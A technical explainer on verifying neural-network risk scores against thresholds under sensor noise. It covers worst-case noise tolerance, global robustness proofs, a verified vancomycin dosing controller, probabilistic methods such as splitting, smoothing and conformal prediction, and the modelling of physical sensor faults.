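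A sensor with an error of at most ε can also be exactly right, so its possible readings include all the true values. In the example, an error of up to 0.05 widens the range of readings from 0.2–0.4 to 0.15–0.45. Any counterexample in the smaller square is also in the larger one, so a network that fails without noise fails with every amount of noise.

The same nesting holds between any two noise boxes, so a property that is true for ε = 0.05 must also be true for ε = 0.03. Vehicle is a language in which engineers write properties of networks, and its tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* tells readers to expect fewer images to pass a robustness check as ε grows.

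The argument holds only if zero error is possible. Suppose τ were 0.25. The example network would then fail without noise, because its score reaches 0.3. If the temperature sensor always read 0.10 too low, the highest score in the normal region would be 0.2, and there would be no false alarm. But the network would be right only because the sensor was faulty, and repairing the sensor would bring the false alarms back.

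Checking without noise also helps to find the cause of a failure. When a network fails a check that includes noise, the designer may blame the sensor and buy a better one. If it fails with perfect readings, the cause must be the training, the scaling of the inputs or the property itself. For example, it's easy to feed the example network percentages instead of fractions, and then a normal room at 30 and 30 gets a score of 59.5. If the property mistakenly gives the highest normal temperature as 0.6 instead of 0.4, the verifier returns a room at 0.6 with a score of 0.7, and the designer can see that the room isn't normal.

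Noise usually makes a proof harder too, because wider ranges leave more units undecided and loosen the bounds. The linear bound for the normal region is 0.40 without noise, which proves the property in one pass. With noise it is 0.40 + 3ε. At ε = 0.05 the property still holds, but the bound rises to 0.55, so the verifier has to split on both units to prove it.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that support this. For a network with 561 inputs, a proof took 1.4 seconds with errors of up to 0.001 but did not finish in two hours with errors of up to 0.01. Sometimes, though, the noise-free property is harder to settle. If τ were 0.301, it would be true but laborious to prove by splitting the region, while at ε = 0.05 a verifier would find a counterexample almost at once.

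The noise-free check is most useful when the proof with realistic noise fails or runs out of time. If that proof succeeds, the check adds nothing, because the proof already covers the noise-free case.

### From a margin to a noise tolerance

A verifier that maximises the score also yields a margin, which is the distance between the worst score and τ. In the normal region the margin is 0.42 − 0.3 = 0.12. To turn it into a noise tolerance, one has to know how fast the score can change. Let L be a number such that the score changes by at most L times the largest error in any input. Then:

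- worst score with noise ≤ worst score without noise + L·ε
- so the property holds whenever ε ≤ margin / L

For the example network, L is the largest sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of x1 and x2 on any linear piece. The sum is 0 where the score is 0, and 2 where the score is x1 − x2, x1 + x2 − 0.5 or 2·x1 − 0.5. So L = 2, and the noise tolerance is at least 0.12 / 2 = 0.06.

A direct calculation confirms it. With noise, the temperature reading can reach 0.4 + ε, so the highest score is 2·(0.4 + ε) − 0.5 = 0.3 + 2ε, which equals 0.42 at ε = 0.06. The rule gives the exact answer here because the score rises at the full rate L from its worst point. In general, it gives only a safe lower limit on the tolerable noise.

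For the dangerous region, the lowest score is 0.9, the margin is 0.48 and the tolerance is 0.24. The network as a whole tolerates only the smaller error, 0.06. Raising τ to 0.6 would make both margins 0.3 and both tolerances 0.15. No network could do better for these two regions, because with a larger error, a reading of 0.55 from both sensors could come from a normal room at 0.4 or a dangerous one at 0.7, and the network's decision to sound the alarm or not would be wrong for one of them.

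L is hard to compute exactly in a larger network. You can quickly get an upper limit by adding up the absolute values of the weights into each unit, taking the largest sum in each layer and multiplying these sums together. For the example, this gives a limit of 2 × 2 = 4 and a tolerance of at least 0.03, which is half the real value. Each layer adds a factor, so if every factor were 10, the limit for six layers would be a million, and it would be better to have a verifier check the noise box directly.

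L must also cover readings just outside the region. Moving the spike from the previous section to temperatures between 0.405 and 0.415 takes it entirely outside the normal region, so the noise-free property holds with the same margin of 0.12. But a temperature reading of 0.41 now gives a score of 0.82, and the noise tolerance falls from 0.06 to about 0.006. A large margin is therefore evidence of noise tolerance only if something also limits how steeply the score can rise nearby.

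### Searching for the smallest harmful error

Bisection can also find the tolerance without L. Because of the nesting, the property holds for every ε below the tolerance and fails for every ε above it. Suppose the search starts between 0 and 0.1, and the verifier returns a proof at 0.05, counterexamples at 0.075 and then 0.0625, and a proof at 0.05625. After ten checks, the remaining interval is about 0.0001 wide. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a similar search to choose ε for each image in a set of test problems. If a check times out, the search can only narrow the tolerance to an interval.

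In the University of York guidance *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe several versions of the smallest harmful perturbation. Local robustness concerns the smallest change to an input that alters the network's prediction. Targeted robustness concerns the smallest change that leads to one particular prediction, such as "slow" for a driver whose reactions are fast. For a risk score with one threshold, the two are the same because only one side is wrong.

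Their other measure, sensitivity, changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. It can also treat upward and downward errors separately, which is very informative for the example network. The table gives the largest error one sensor can have with both threshold properties still holding, assuming the other sensor is accurate.

| Sensor in error | Reads too high | Reads too low |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.06, then a false alarm | 0.48, then a missed alarm |
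| Gas | 0.12, then a false alarm | No limit |

A dead gas sensor that always reads 0 would break neither property. The designer might well ask what the gas sensor contributes.

The smallest harmful perturbation depends on where the search starts. The smallest error that reaches the threshold is 0.16 from the middle of the normal region, at x1 = x2 = 0.3, but only 0.06 from the hottest normal room. Testing only inputs recorded on mild days would therefore overestimate the tolerance. Grese and Pasareanu partly address this by grouping similar data points that have the same label and using a verifier to find the radius around each group's centre within which the prediction stays the same. They suggest that a running system could use these regions to measure confidence in the network's predictions.

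The guidance draws on an analysis of DeepTake, a network that predicts whether, how soon and how well a driver will take back control of a car. According to *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021), its accuracy on these three predictions was 96%, 93% and 83%. The project planned to use the robustness results to make decisions more cautious, but this was still under development.

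Bellotti and colleagues instead measured how often noise causes a violation. Their network parks a simulated Audi using 61 lidar rays (laser distance measurements) and some signals from the car. They took one recorded moment from each of three successful parking attempts and defined two dangerous outputs for each moment, such as a throttle of at least 0.9 together with a hard left turn. They used the verifier Marabou to prove that none of the six dangerous outputs occurs with clean readings. But every input was fixed at its recorded value, so running the network on those three inputs would have shown the same thing.

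The team then added noise to the lidar readings and ran each test 1,000 times. Gaussian noise shifts the readings by random amounts, while pixel noise replaces some of them, as rain or a dead pixel might. Gaussian noise did more harm. At low and medium noise, some runs produced dangerous outputs, including 11% of runs for the hard left turn under Gaussian noise. As the noise grew further, violations became rarer in almost all the tests because the network often kept the car stationary.

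This is consistent with the nesting argument. Failures can become less frequent as noise grows, but the worst case can't improve, because a larger noise box contains every smaller one. The drop in violations is also limited evidence of safety, since all six dangerous outputs require some throttle and a car that never moves would pass every test.

### From single points to all inputs

A stronger guarantee would require the network to make the same decision for any two readings that differ by at most ε. Athavale and colleagues explain that no useful classifier can satisfy this, because its decision has to change somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. A risk score has the same problem, since almost identical readings may give scores of 0.419 and 0.421.

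They exclude uncertain cases by applying the property only when the network's confidence in its decision exceeds a fixed level. The asymmetric version requires this confidence for one reading of the pair, while the weaker, symmetric version requires it for both. The symmetric version is enough if the system refers every low-confidence decision to a person.

For a risk score, distance from τ can replace confidence. If ε = 0.05 and L = 2, noise changes the example network's score by at most 0.1. Any score below 0.32 or above 0.52 is therefore on the same side of τ as the score for the true values. This holds for every input, including those outside both operating regions.

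To prove the property for a classifier, one has to compare two runs of the same network. Bounding each run separately would lose the fact that their inputs are close. Athavale and colleagues keep track of it with a special kind of zonotope. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the pair of readings is:

- x = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·b
- y = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·c

Each of a, b and c varies between −1 and 1. The shared term a moves both readings across the range together, while b and c can separate them by at most 0.1. The method also computes a formula for the difference between the two runs at every layer, which gives much tighter bounds than subtracting one run's range from the other's. If the bounds are inconclusive, the method splits the range of one of the terms and tries again.

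The table shows some results from the tool TwoSafe, with a two-hour time limit. The activity network classifies movements such as walking and standing from 561 inputs. Unless the table states otherwise, a time means that TwoSafe proved the property.

| Network | ε | Confidence level | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | Time-out | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
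| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| Activity | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| Activity | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 6.3 s |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 s |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.8 | Time-out | Time-out |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.9 | Time-out | 11 s |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s |

A higher confidence level generally shortens the proof because it leaves fewer inputs to cover. For ACAS Xu, the symmetric proof took 168,798 splits at a level of 0.6 and 2,838 at 0.99. Handling the activity network's 500 ReLU units is a large advance over the earlier method, which handled at most 15. The input errors are still small, however, since ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of the activity network's input range of −1 to 1.

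Such a guarantee can also be empty, meaning that it holds only because no input reaches the required confidence. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reach it for every network except ACAS Xu, so nobody knows whether the long proofs for ACAS Xu cover any decision. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searches for the lowest confidence level at which a network is robust. For larger perturbations on one dataset, no valid input reaches that level, so the guarantee is empty.

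### A proof about drug doses that assumes exact measurements

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) show how much one can build on a noise-free property. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections; too low a dose fails to cure the patient, and too high a dose can damage the kidneys. Their network chooses each dose from the concentration of the drug in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and the team trained it on simulated data from 50 patients.

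The threshold here is a safe limit on the concentration, and the number to compare with it is the peak that the next dose would cause. In the standard model that the team uses, a dose D raises the concentration after time t by:

C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

The constants ka and ke describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The rise peaks at time ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke). For a given patient that time is fixed, so the peak is simply a constant p times the dose. The property of one dose is then:

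c + p · dose ≤ safe limit, for every concentration c from 0 to the safe limit

The property must also hold for every temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C, every age from 18 to 89, and similar ranges of weight and white cell count. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the same case and gives one set of constants (ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5, V = 10 and a safe limit of 30). These give p ≈ 0.0415, so the network may prescribe a dose of at most about 240 at a concentration of 20 and must prescribe nothing at 30.

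Since p is a fixed number, the property is linear in the network's input and output, and Marabou can check it. The exponentials in p may be irrational, so the team replaces them with fractions rounded in the safe direction. Marabou also has trouble with strict inequalities, so the team checks concentrations in the top 1% of the range separately and requires the dose there to be small enough to count as zero.

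A bound on one dose does not automatically bound a long treatment, because doses accumulate. Sirman and colleagues close this gap by induction:

1. After the first dose, the concentration stays within the safe limit by the property of one dose.
2. Suppose it has stayed within the limit up to the moment of the next dose, and call its value at that moment c.
3. The earlier doses have all passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall from c.
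4. The new dose adds at most p times its size, and the property of one dose keeps the sum within the limit.

The third step requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak. The conclusion then holds for any number of doses. Marabou proved the property for the trained network, and Rocq, a proof checker, verified the induction, which takes about 1,200 lines. The total in the formal proof includes only drug that the controller has given, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start. The induction would still hold if that drug were added as another declining term.

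In this proof, neither Sirman and colleagues nor Daggitt and colleagues model error in the measured concentration. The method can include sensor error, as Daggitt and colleagues show in another proof, about a car in a crosswind. There, the road extends 3 units to each side of its centre and the position sensor may be wrong by up to 0.25, so the network must behave correctly for every reading up to 3.25 units from the centre.

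Suppose the sensor always reads the concentration c too low by δ. The network then receives m = c − δ, and the dosing proof guarantees that m + p·dose is at most the safe limit. The true peak, c + p·dose, is δ higher, so the proof only guarantees that it is at most the safe limit plus δ. With a safe limit of 30 and δ = 2, the concentration could reach 32. The induction still works, because the reading itself never exceeds 30.

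An error that varies between doses is worse. Suppose the sensor reads 2 too low at one dose and is accurate at the next. The first dose may take the true concentration to 32. If it is still above 30 at the next dose, the accurate reading is outside the range that Marabou checked, and the proof places no limit on what the network prescribes. This is unlikely with the printed constants and an interval of 2 time units, because less than 1% of a dose's peak remains by then. But the theorem also allows an interval as short as the time to the peak, about 0.25, in which case the next reading comes when the concentration is highest.

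The designer could repair the proof by checking a slightly different property. For errors of up to 2 in either direction, the verifier would have to cover readings up to 32. The network would have to keep m + 2 + p·dose at or below 30, and give no dose for readings above 28. The true concentration would then stay within 30 however the error varied within those limits, but the patient would receive somewhat less of the drug.

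### Networks that pass by doing nothing

A network that always prescribes a dose of zero satisfies the overdose limit but leaves the patient untreated. Sirman and colleagues check that the dose is never negative, but no property sets a minimum above zero, and they did not evaluate how well the network doses. They say their goal was to show that a network can be trained to meet the specification, not to produce a good controller. A hospital would need at least one more property, such as a minimum dose for a feverish patient with little of the drug in their blood.

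Measuring noise tolerance can't reveal this problem. If the example network's score were always 0, L would be 0 and the normal region's property would hold under any error, so the network would rate as the most robust possible. Only the dangerous region's property rules out such a network. A score that always equals τ would satisfy both properties as written, but requiring a small margin on each side excludes that too.

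Even a network that passes in both directions may be unsuitable for a particular sensor. The tolerance of 0.06 was calculated from the network's weights, the threshold and the operating regions, not from sensor data. A temperature sensor that stays within 0.02 of the true value is accurate enough, but one that drifts upwards by 0.01 a month uses up the whole tolerance in six months. That drift rate cannot be calculated from the network.

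## The case for bounding the probability of a wrong crossing

A noise tolerance of 0.06 covers only errors up to 0.06, and random noise often has no hard limit. Engineers usually model it with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which large errors are rare but never impossible. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, point out that verifiers that work with bounded ranges can hardly handle such noise. With Gaussian sensor noise, the example network's threshold property for the normal region is false however good the sensors are, because there is always some chance of an error large enough to set off the alarm.

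On the statistical view, verification should bound the probability that a score wrongly crosses the threshold. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that most applications can accept some risk, so it is enough to show that a violation is less likely than a chosen limit. Engineers already treat the rest of an alarm this way, since batteries and sirens have failure rates. Even if the network never errs, the alarm can still fail because a sensor dies.

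Sampling also works on networks of almost any size, since it only requires running them. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, certified image classifiers with up to about 50 million units. This matters less for the small networks behind many risk scores, which verifiers now handle in minutes, but it still matters for scores computed from camera images.

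### The false-alarm rate in one room

Take a room that stays at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, and suppose that both sensors have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The correct score is 0.3. Near these values the score is 2·x1 − 0.5, so it exceeds 0.42 when the temperature error exceeds 0.06:

- 0.06 / 0.02 = 3 standard deviations
- chance of an error above 3 standard deviations ≈ 0.00135, or 0.135%
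- 3,600 × 0.00135 ≈ 4.9 false alarms an hour, at one independent reading a second

Noise can also switch off the unit h2, which changes the formula, but this happens in only about 0.02% of readings. A wrong crossing would then require the two readings to add up to more than 0.92, nearly eight standard deviations away, so this case adds almost nothing to the probability.

The rate depends very strongly on the quality of the sensor.

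| Standard deviation | Chance per reading | False alarms in this room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 billion | One in 32 years |
| 0.015 | 1 in 32,000 | One every 9 hours |
| 0.02 | 1 in 740 | 5 an hour |
| 0.03 | 1 in 44 | 82 an hour |

Halving the noise from 0.02 to 0.01 turns an unusable alarm into an excellent one. Averaging four independent readings before they reach the network also halves the noise. A yes-or-no check over all possible Gaussian errors would fail all four sensors.

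The false alarm rate also depends on conditions in the room. At x1 = x2 = 0.3, a false alarm requires an error of eight standard deviations, and the same calculation gives one in about fifty million years. That figure isn't credible, because some fault would disrupt the sensor long before then. The Gaussian curve may describe ordinary noise well, but nobody has observed errors in its far tail.

### How many clean tests are enough

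When the rate is too hard to calculate, an engineer can run tests and count the failures. If each independent test fails with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, n must be so large that a network with p = 0.001 would pass every test at most 5% of the time:

- 0.999^n ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 clean samples are therefore enough, and in general the number needed is roughly 3/p. In the example room, where the true rate is 0.135%, 3,000 tests would produce four false alarms on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 1.7%.

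Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a billion this way takes three billion samples with no failures. Estimating the rate takes even more samples than bounding it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability near 10^−r with an error of 10% takes about 10^(r+2) samples, enough to produce about a hundred failures.

The 3/p rule applies only when no failures are observed. Provero, a tool built by Baluta and colleagues, allows some failures. The user chooses a tolerated failure rate θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. If the true failure rate is at most θ, the tool returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true rate is above θ + η, it returns "no" with at least that probability. If the true rate is between θ and θ + η, either result is acceptable.

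Estimating the rate precisely enough to compare it with θ takes over 55 million samples when θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%. Provero starts with rougher comparisons, which show whether the rate is far below or far above θ, and narrows them only if the result is unclear. It stops after 4,246 samples if the true rate is 30%, but needs no fewer samples than the direct estimate if the true rate is almost exactly θ. It works without the network's weights and assumes only that the samples are independent.

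### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Plain sampling wastes nearly all its effort on readings that are nowhere near the threshold. Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951, to concentrate on the dangerous ones:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the assumed distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the highest tenth of the scores reach, or use τ if at least a tenth already exceed it.
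3. Discard the inputs below the level and fill their places with copies of the others.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that takes its score below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches τ, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

In the example room, the levels would be about 0.351 and 0.393, and about 13.5% of the inputs above 0.393 would also exceed 0.42. The product, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.135, is the 0.135% calculated above, but each round only has to estimate a probability of at least one in ten. If the property is true, the level never reaches τ, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero when the running estimate falls below a limit chosen in advance.

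They tried this on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network, 172 of which were known to be false. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per property missed eight of the false ones. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The estimates also show changes that a yes-or-no result would miss. When the team trained another network to resist small perturbations, its resistance to perturbations three times as large began to fall after about 20 rounds of training.

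A reported zero does not prove that the true probability is zero. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples per level can make the estimate badly wrong. Splitting also relies on near-failures lying close to failures, and they don't always. Suppose the spike at a temperature of 0.31 were so narrow that none of the first 10,000 samples landed in it. The procedure would keep the hottest rooms, move towards x1 = 0.4, and probably never find the spike. Webb and colleagues accept that an adversary could exploit such a failure, and they recommend their method for inputs that arise by chance.

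The best-known successor, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), tries to measure closeness to failure better by comparing inputs in a trained network's internal representation, where failures and normal cases are separated. On misclassified handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of a carefully tuned traditional version. Estimating a probability near one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples with splitting, compared with ten million with plain sampling.

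A risk score is already a natural measure of closeness, so an alarm designer may not need the learned one unless the score contains spikes. The statistical guarantee in *SCARCE* is also less useful for safety than it may appear, because it limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, while a safety engineer mainly fears an estimate that is too low.

### Calculating the probability from the noise

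A proof over a bounded region can also bound a probability without any testing. The example network's property holds for all errors up to 0.06. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, both stay within that limit in 99.46% of readings, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.54% anywhere in the normal region.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, apply this idea to ellipsoids instead of boxes. Given the mean and covariance of the noise (its spread in each input and how the inputs vary together), they find an ellipsoid that contains the noisy readings with probability at least p. If the score stays on the right side of the threshold throughout the ellipsoid, the probability of a wrong crossing is at most 1 − p.

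For the example room, the ellipsoid is a circle with a radius of 0.06, or r = 3 standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian, the chance that a reading falls outside it is e^(−r²/2) = e^(−4.5). If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality limits that chance to at most n/r² for n inputs, which is 2/9 here.

| Method | What it assumes about the noise | Bound on a false alarm |
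|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | Independent and Gaussian | 0.135% |
| Noise box | Independent and Gaussian | 0.54% |
| Circle | Independent and Gaussian | 1.1% |
| Circle | Mean and covariance only | 22% |

Fazlyab and colleagues check an ellipsoid by replacing each ReLU with quadratic constraints and solving a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices. Their experiments used networks with one hidden layer of at most 50 units. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) tried the approach on larger networks, and it ran out of memory or time.

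Wang and Tsiotras's method extends branch and bound to probabilities, using the linear bounds in each case to calculate bounds on how often noise leads to a violation. With Gaussian noise and a limit of two minutes, it settled 60 of the 62 Collins Aerospace problems on remaining useful life. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks it settled only 48%, while an older method that splits the inputs settled 92%. In practice, Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities within each case by sampling, so the results carry a statistical uncertainty, usually below one in 10,000.

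Those tests required only that the property hold with probability 95%. At one reading a second, an alarm that barely met this requirement could give 180 false alarms an hour.

Li and colleagues compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability itself. They divide the inputs into boxes, use CROWN to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and add up the Gaussian probabilities of the boxes. For nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the two bounds was between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, it reached 65 points. These bounds are far too wide to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

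### How far the score goes wrong

A failure rate counts a score of 0.43 the same as a score of 2. Tail-risk measures, which come from finance, also reflect the size of the violation. The *value-at-risk* at level β is the value that the score stays at or below with probability β. The *conditional value-at-risk* is the average score in the worst 1 − β of cases.

In the example room, whether the network passes depends on the choice of β. At β = 0.9, the value-at-risk is 0.351 and the conditional value-at-risk is 0.370, both below τ. At β = 0.999, they are 0.424 and 0.435, both above τ.

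Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply these measures to whole runs of a system. For a small self-driving car, they record how close it comes to a wall during each run. For an alarm, the equivalent would be the highest score in an hour. An advantage of using whole runs is that errors within a run can depend on each other, as long as the runs are independent.

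To allow for the limited number of runs N, the team raises the level from β to β + c, where c = √(ln(π²N²/3δ) / 2N). With 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, c is 0.016, so the 91.6th percentile of the recorded values is a safe upper bound for β = 0.9. The same number of runs gives no bound for β above about 0.984. For β = 0.999, the formula needs about 19 million runs, although 3,000 runs without a failure would show that fewer than one run in a thousand fails.

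### Smoothing the score

Randomised smoothing changes the detector itself. For each reading, the system adds artificial Gaussian noise to many copies and runs the network on each one. Baluta and colleagues describe the version for classifiers, which returns the most common class. For a risk score, the alarm would sound only if the median score exceeded τ.

Suppose a share q of the copies exceeds τ, with q below one half, and the added noise has standard deviation s. If the two sensors' readings have further errors e1 and e2, the alarm stays silent as long as √(e1² + e2²) is less than s·Φ⁻¹(1 − q), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the example room with s = 0.05, a copy crosses τ when its temperature noise exceeds 0.06, or 1.2 standard deviations, so q is 11.5%. The permitted error is 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06, the same as without smoothing.

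Smoothing is much more useful when the score has a spike. At a temperature of 0.31 and a gas level of 0.3, the spiked network gives a false alarm even with perfect sensors. But only about 4% of the noisy copies cross τ, so the smoothed alarm stays silent and would stay silent for any error shorter than about 0.09.

This guarantee covers every error up to a given size, so it requires no assumption about the sensor's own noise. Only the estimate of q relies on sampling. However, the network has to run many times for each reading, and the smoothing would also erase a narrow region where the alarm should sound. Baluta and colleagues say that the best network to smooth is the one with the smallest share of wrong results nearby, even if another network's nearest wrong result is farther away.

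### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded scores into a bound on the next one. An engineer collects m scores from normal rooms and sorts them from lowest to highest. A new score from the same distribution is no higher than the ℓ-th score with probability at least 1 − ε, where ℓ = (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 999 scores and ε = 1%, ℓ is 990. If the 990th score is below τ, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

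That probability averages over all the sets of scores the engineer might have collected. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter form that separates the failure rate from the confidence in it. The confidence that the true failure rate is below 1% is only about 54% with the 990th score, but 97% with the 995th. With the highest score, the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, the same as in the zero-failure rule.

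Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to networks that label every pixel of an image, which are too large for exact verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, a standard verification tool, included conformal prediction in 2025 because it scales better to large networks and inputs, though it provides only probabilistic guarantees. Conformal prediction doesn't require readings to follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution, but future readings must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

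### When the assumed distribution is wrong

All these methods except smoothing depend on where the samples or the noise model came from. Cleaveland and colleagues trained six controllers for their car using lidar with uniform random noise, and all six were safe at β = 0.9 under that noise. All six became unsafe when five of the 21 lidar rays dropped out, as can happen with reflective surfaces, and also under a generative model trained on real lidar recordings. The controller with the lowest value-at-risk under the original noise had the highest under the model of real lidar, so the ranking under the original noise was also wrong.

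Fitting the distribution to ordinary measurements provides little information about rare errors, even though the model trained on recordings produced steering commands closer to those from real lidar than the other two noise models did. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) gives an example from outside machine learning, the collapse of slopes. A curve fitted to 1,000 simulated slopes, only one of which failed, put the probability of failure at 0.24%, while sampling that concentrated on failures gave 0.091%. The curve happened to overestimate the risk in this case, but a curve fitted to sensor errors would underestimate it if the sensor made more large errors than the curve predicted.

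One can instead take the worst case over a family of distributions, as in the 22% bound above. Only the temperature error matters in the example room, so a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality lowers the bound to 1/(1 + 3²) = 10%. This bound can't be lowered further without knowing more about the noise. A sensor reaches it by reading 0.06 too high one time in ten and about 0.0067 too low the rest of the time. Its error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, and it brings the score up to τ in 10% of readings. The worst-case bound allows for up to 360 false alarms an hour, while Gaussian noise would cause about five.

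Cleaveland and colleagues also bound how much a system's risk can increase when the system changes, using the distance between its old and new runs. The bounds held for all six controllers but were more than ten times the value-at-risk estimated under the new noise.

Errors that persist from one reading to the next group false alarms together without changing their expected number, which is 4.9 an hour in the example room. If the errors are independent, fewer than 1% of hours pass without a false alarm. If the error stays constant for an hour at a time, more than 99.8% of hours have no false alarms, but in the others all 3,600 readings are wrong. Persistent errors also make the test less informative. A detector delivers 3,000 readings in 50 minutes, but if its error barely changes in that time, they provide little more information than one reading.

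An average over rooms can be just as misleading. If all conditions in the normal region are equally likely, the example network averages one false alarm every seven hours, but a room that stays at 0.4 gets five an hour.

Conditional guarantees reduce this problem by bounding the failure rate separately for different conditions. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this for a vision system's errors and combines the bounds with a calculation of where the vehicle can go. For the alarm, an engineer could divide the normal region into ten temperature bands. The hottest band would have a failure rate of 0.04%, ten times the region's average. But each band needs its own 3,000 clean samples to show a rate below 0.1%, and the hottest band's rate is still an average, lower than the 0.135% at its upper edge.

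Temperature bands would not help if the errors differed between detectors instead of between readings. If each detector had a constant temperature error, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across the production line, then in rooms at 0.4 one detector in 740 would sound the alarm continuously and the others would never give a false alarm. The manufacturer's average false-alarm rate would still be 0.135%, and only a test of each detector would find the bad ones.

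## The case for modelling how the sensor really varies

When a detector always reads too high, the cause is usually physical, such as a badly adjusted amplifier, and engineers often know how that cause changes the readings. A noise box doesn't use this knowledge and lets every reading err by up to ε independently of the others. If the shape of the error matters more than its size, a check should instead cover variation in the physical causes, such as the gain of the amplifier, the blur of the lens or the position of the camera.

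A noise box leaves out readings that real sensors produce. The example network passes with ε = 0.05, but a temperature sensor stuck at 0.2 in a room at 0.7 is wrong by 0.5. The box also includes readings that no sensor produces, and a property can fail because of those readings alone.

Both problems are worse for images. If a camera moves slightly, a sharp edge between black and white may shift by one pixel. The pixels along the edge then change from 0 to 1, so only a box with ε = 1 contains the new image, and that box contains every possible image. A change in brightness shifts all pixels by the same amount, but the smallest box that contains it also contains every pattern in which some pixels get brighter and others darker by up to that amount.

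### Putting the sensor in front of the network

The alternative is to write a function g that computes the readings from physical parameters p, and to feed its output into the risk model f. The threshold property is then f(g(p)) ≤ τ, or f(g(p)) ≥ τ, for every p in a box. If g uses only operations that verifiers support, such as weighted sums and ReLU units, then f(g(p)) is a network with a few more layers, and an ordinary verifier can check it.

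Take a gain error in the example network's temperature sensor, in a room at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3. With a gain of k, the readings are 0.4k and 0.3. Substituting them into the network gives:

- h1 = ReLU(0.4k + 0.3 − 0.5) = ReLU(0.4k − 0.2)
- h2 = ReLU(0.4k − 0.3)

The new network has one input, the gain k. When k is between 0.9 and 1.1, both units stay on, so the score is 0.8k − 0.5, which is at most 0.38. The property holds in this room, and it would hold for any gain up to 1.15.

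The check covers the whole normal region only if the true temperature varies too. The reading is then a product of two unknowns, which verifiers built for linear operations can't represent directly. Here the product is easy to bound by hand. The highest reading is 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.44, so 0.38 is also the highest score in the region. For images, researchers usually fix the scene and check one recorded image at a time.

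A noise box gives a much worse result for the same fault. In a room at 0.9, a 10% gain error changes the reading by 0.09, so a single box for both operating regions needs ε = 0.09. The network fails that check because the box includes a reading of 0.49 for a normal room at 0.4, which gives a score of 0.48. But a 10% gain error changes the reading in that room by only 0.04. Gain errors are largest in hot rooms, where the alarm should sound anyway.

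The same calculation works for other faults. The table shows what the example network tolerates in both regions when the gas sensor is accurate.

| Fault in the temperature sensor | Reading | Tolerated range |
|---|---|---|
| Gain error | k · x1 | k from 0.32 to 1.15 |
| Bias | x1 + b | b from −0.48 to 0.06 |
| Drift of 0.01 a month | x1 + 0.01·m | m up to 6 months |
| Stuck | s | s from 0.22 to 0.46 |

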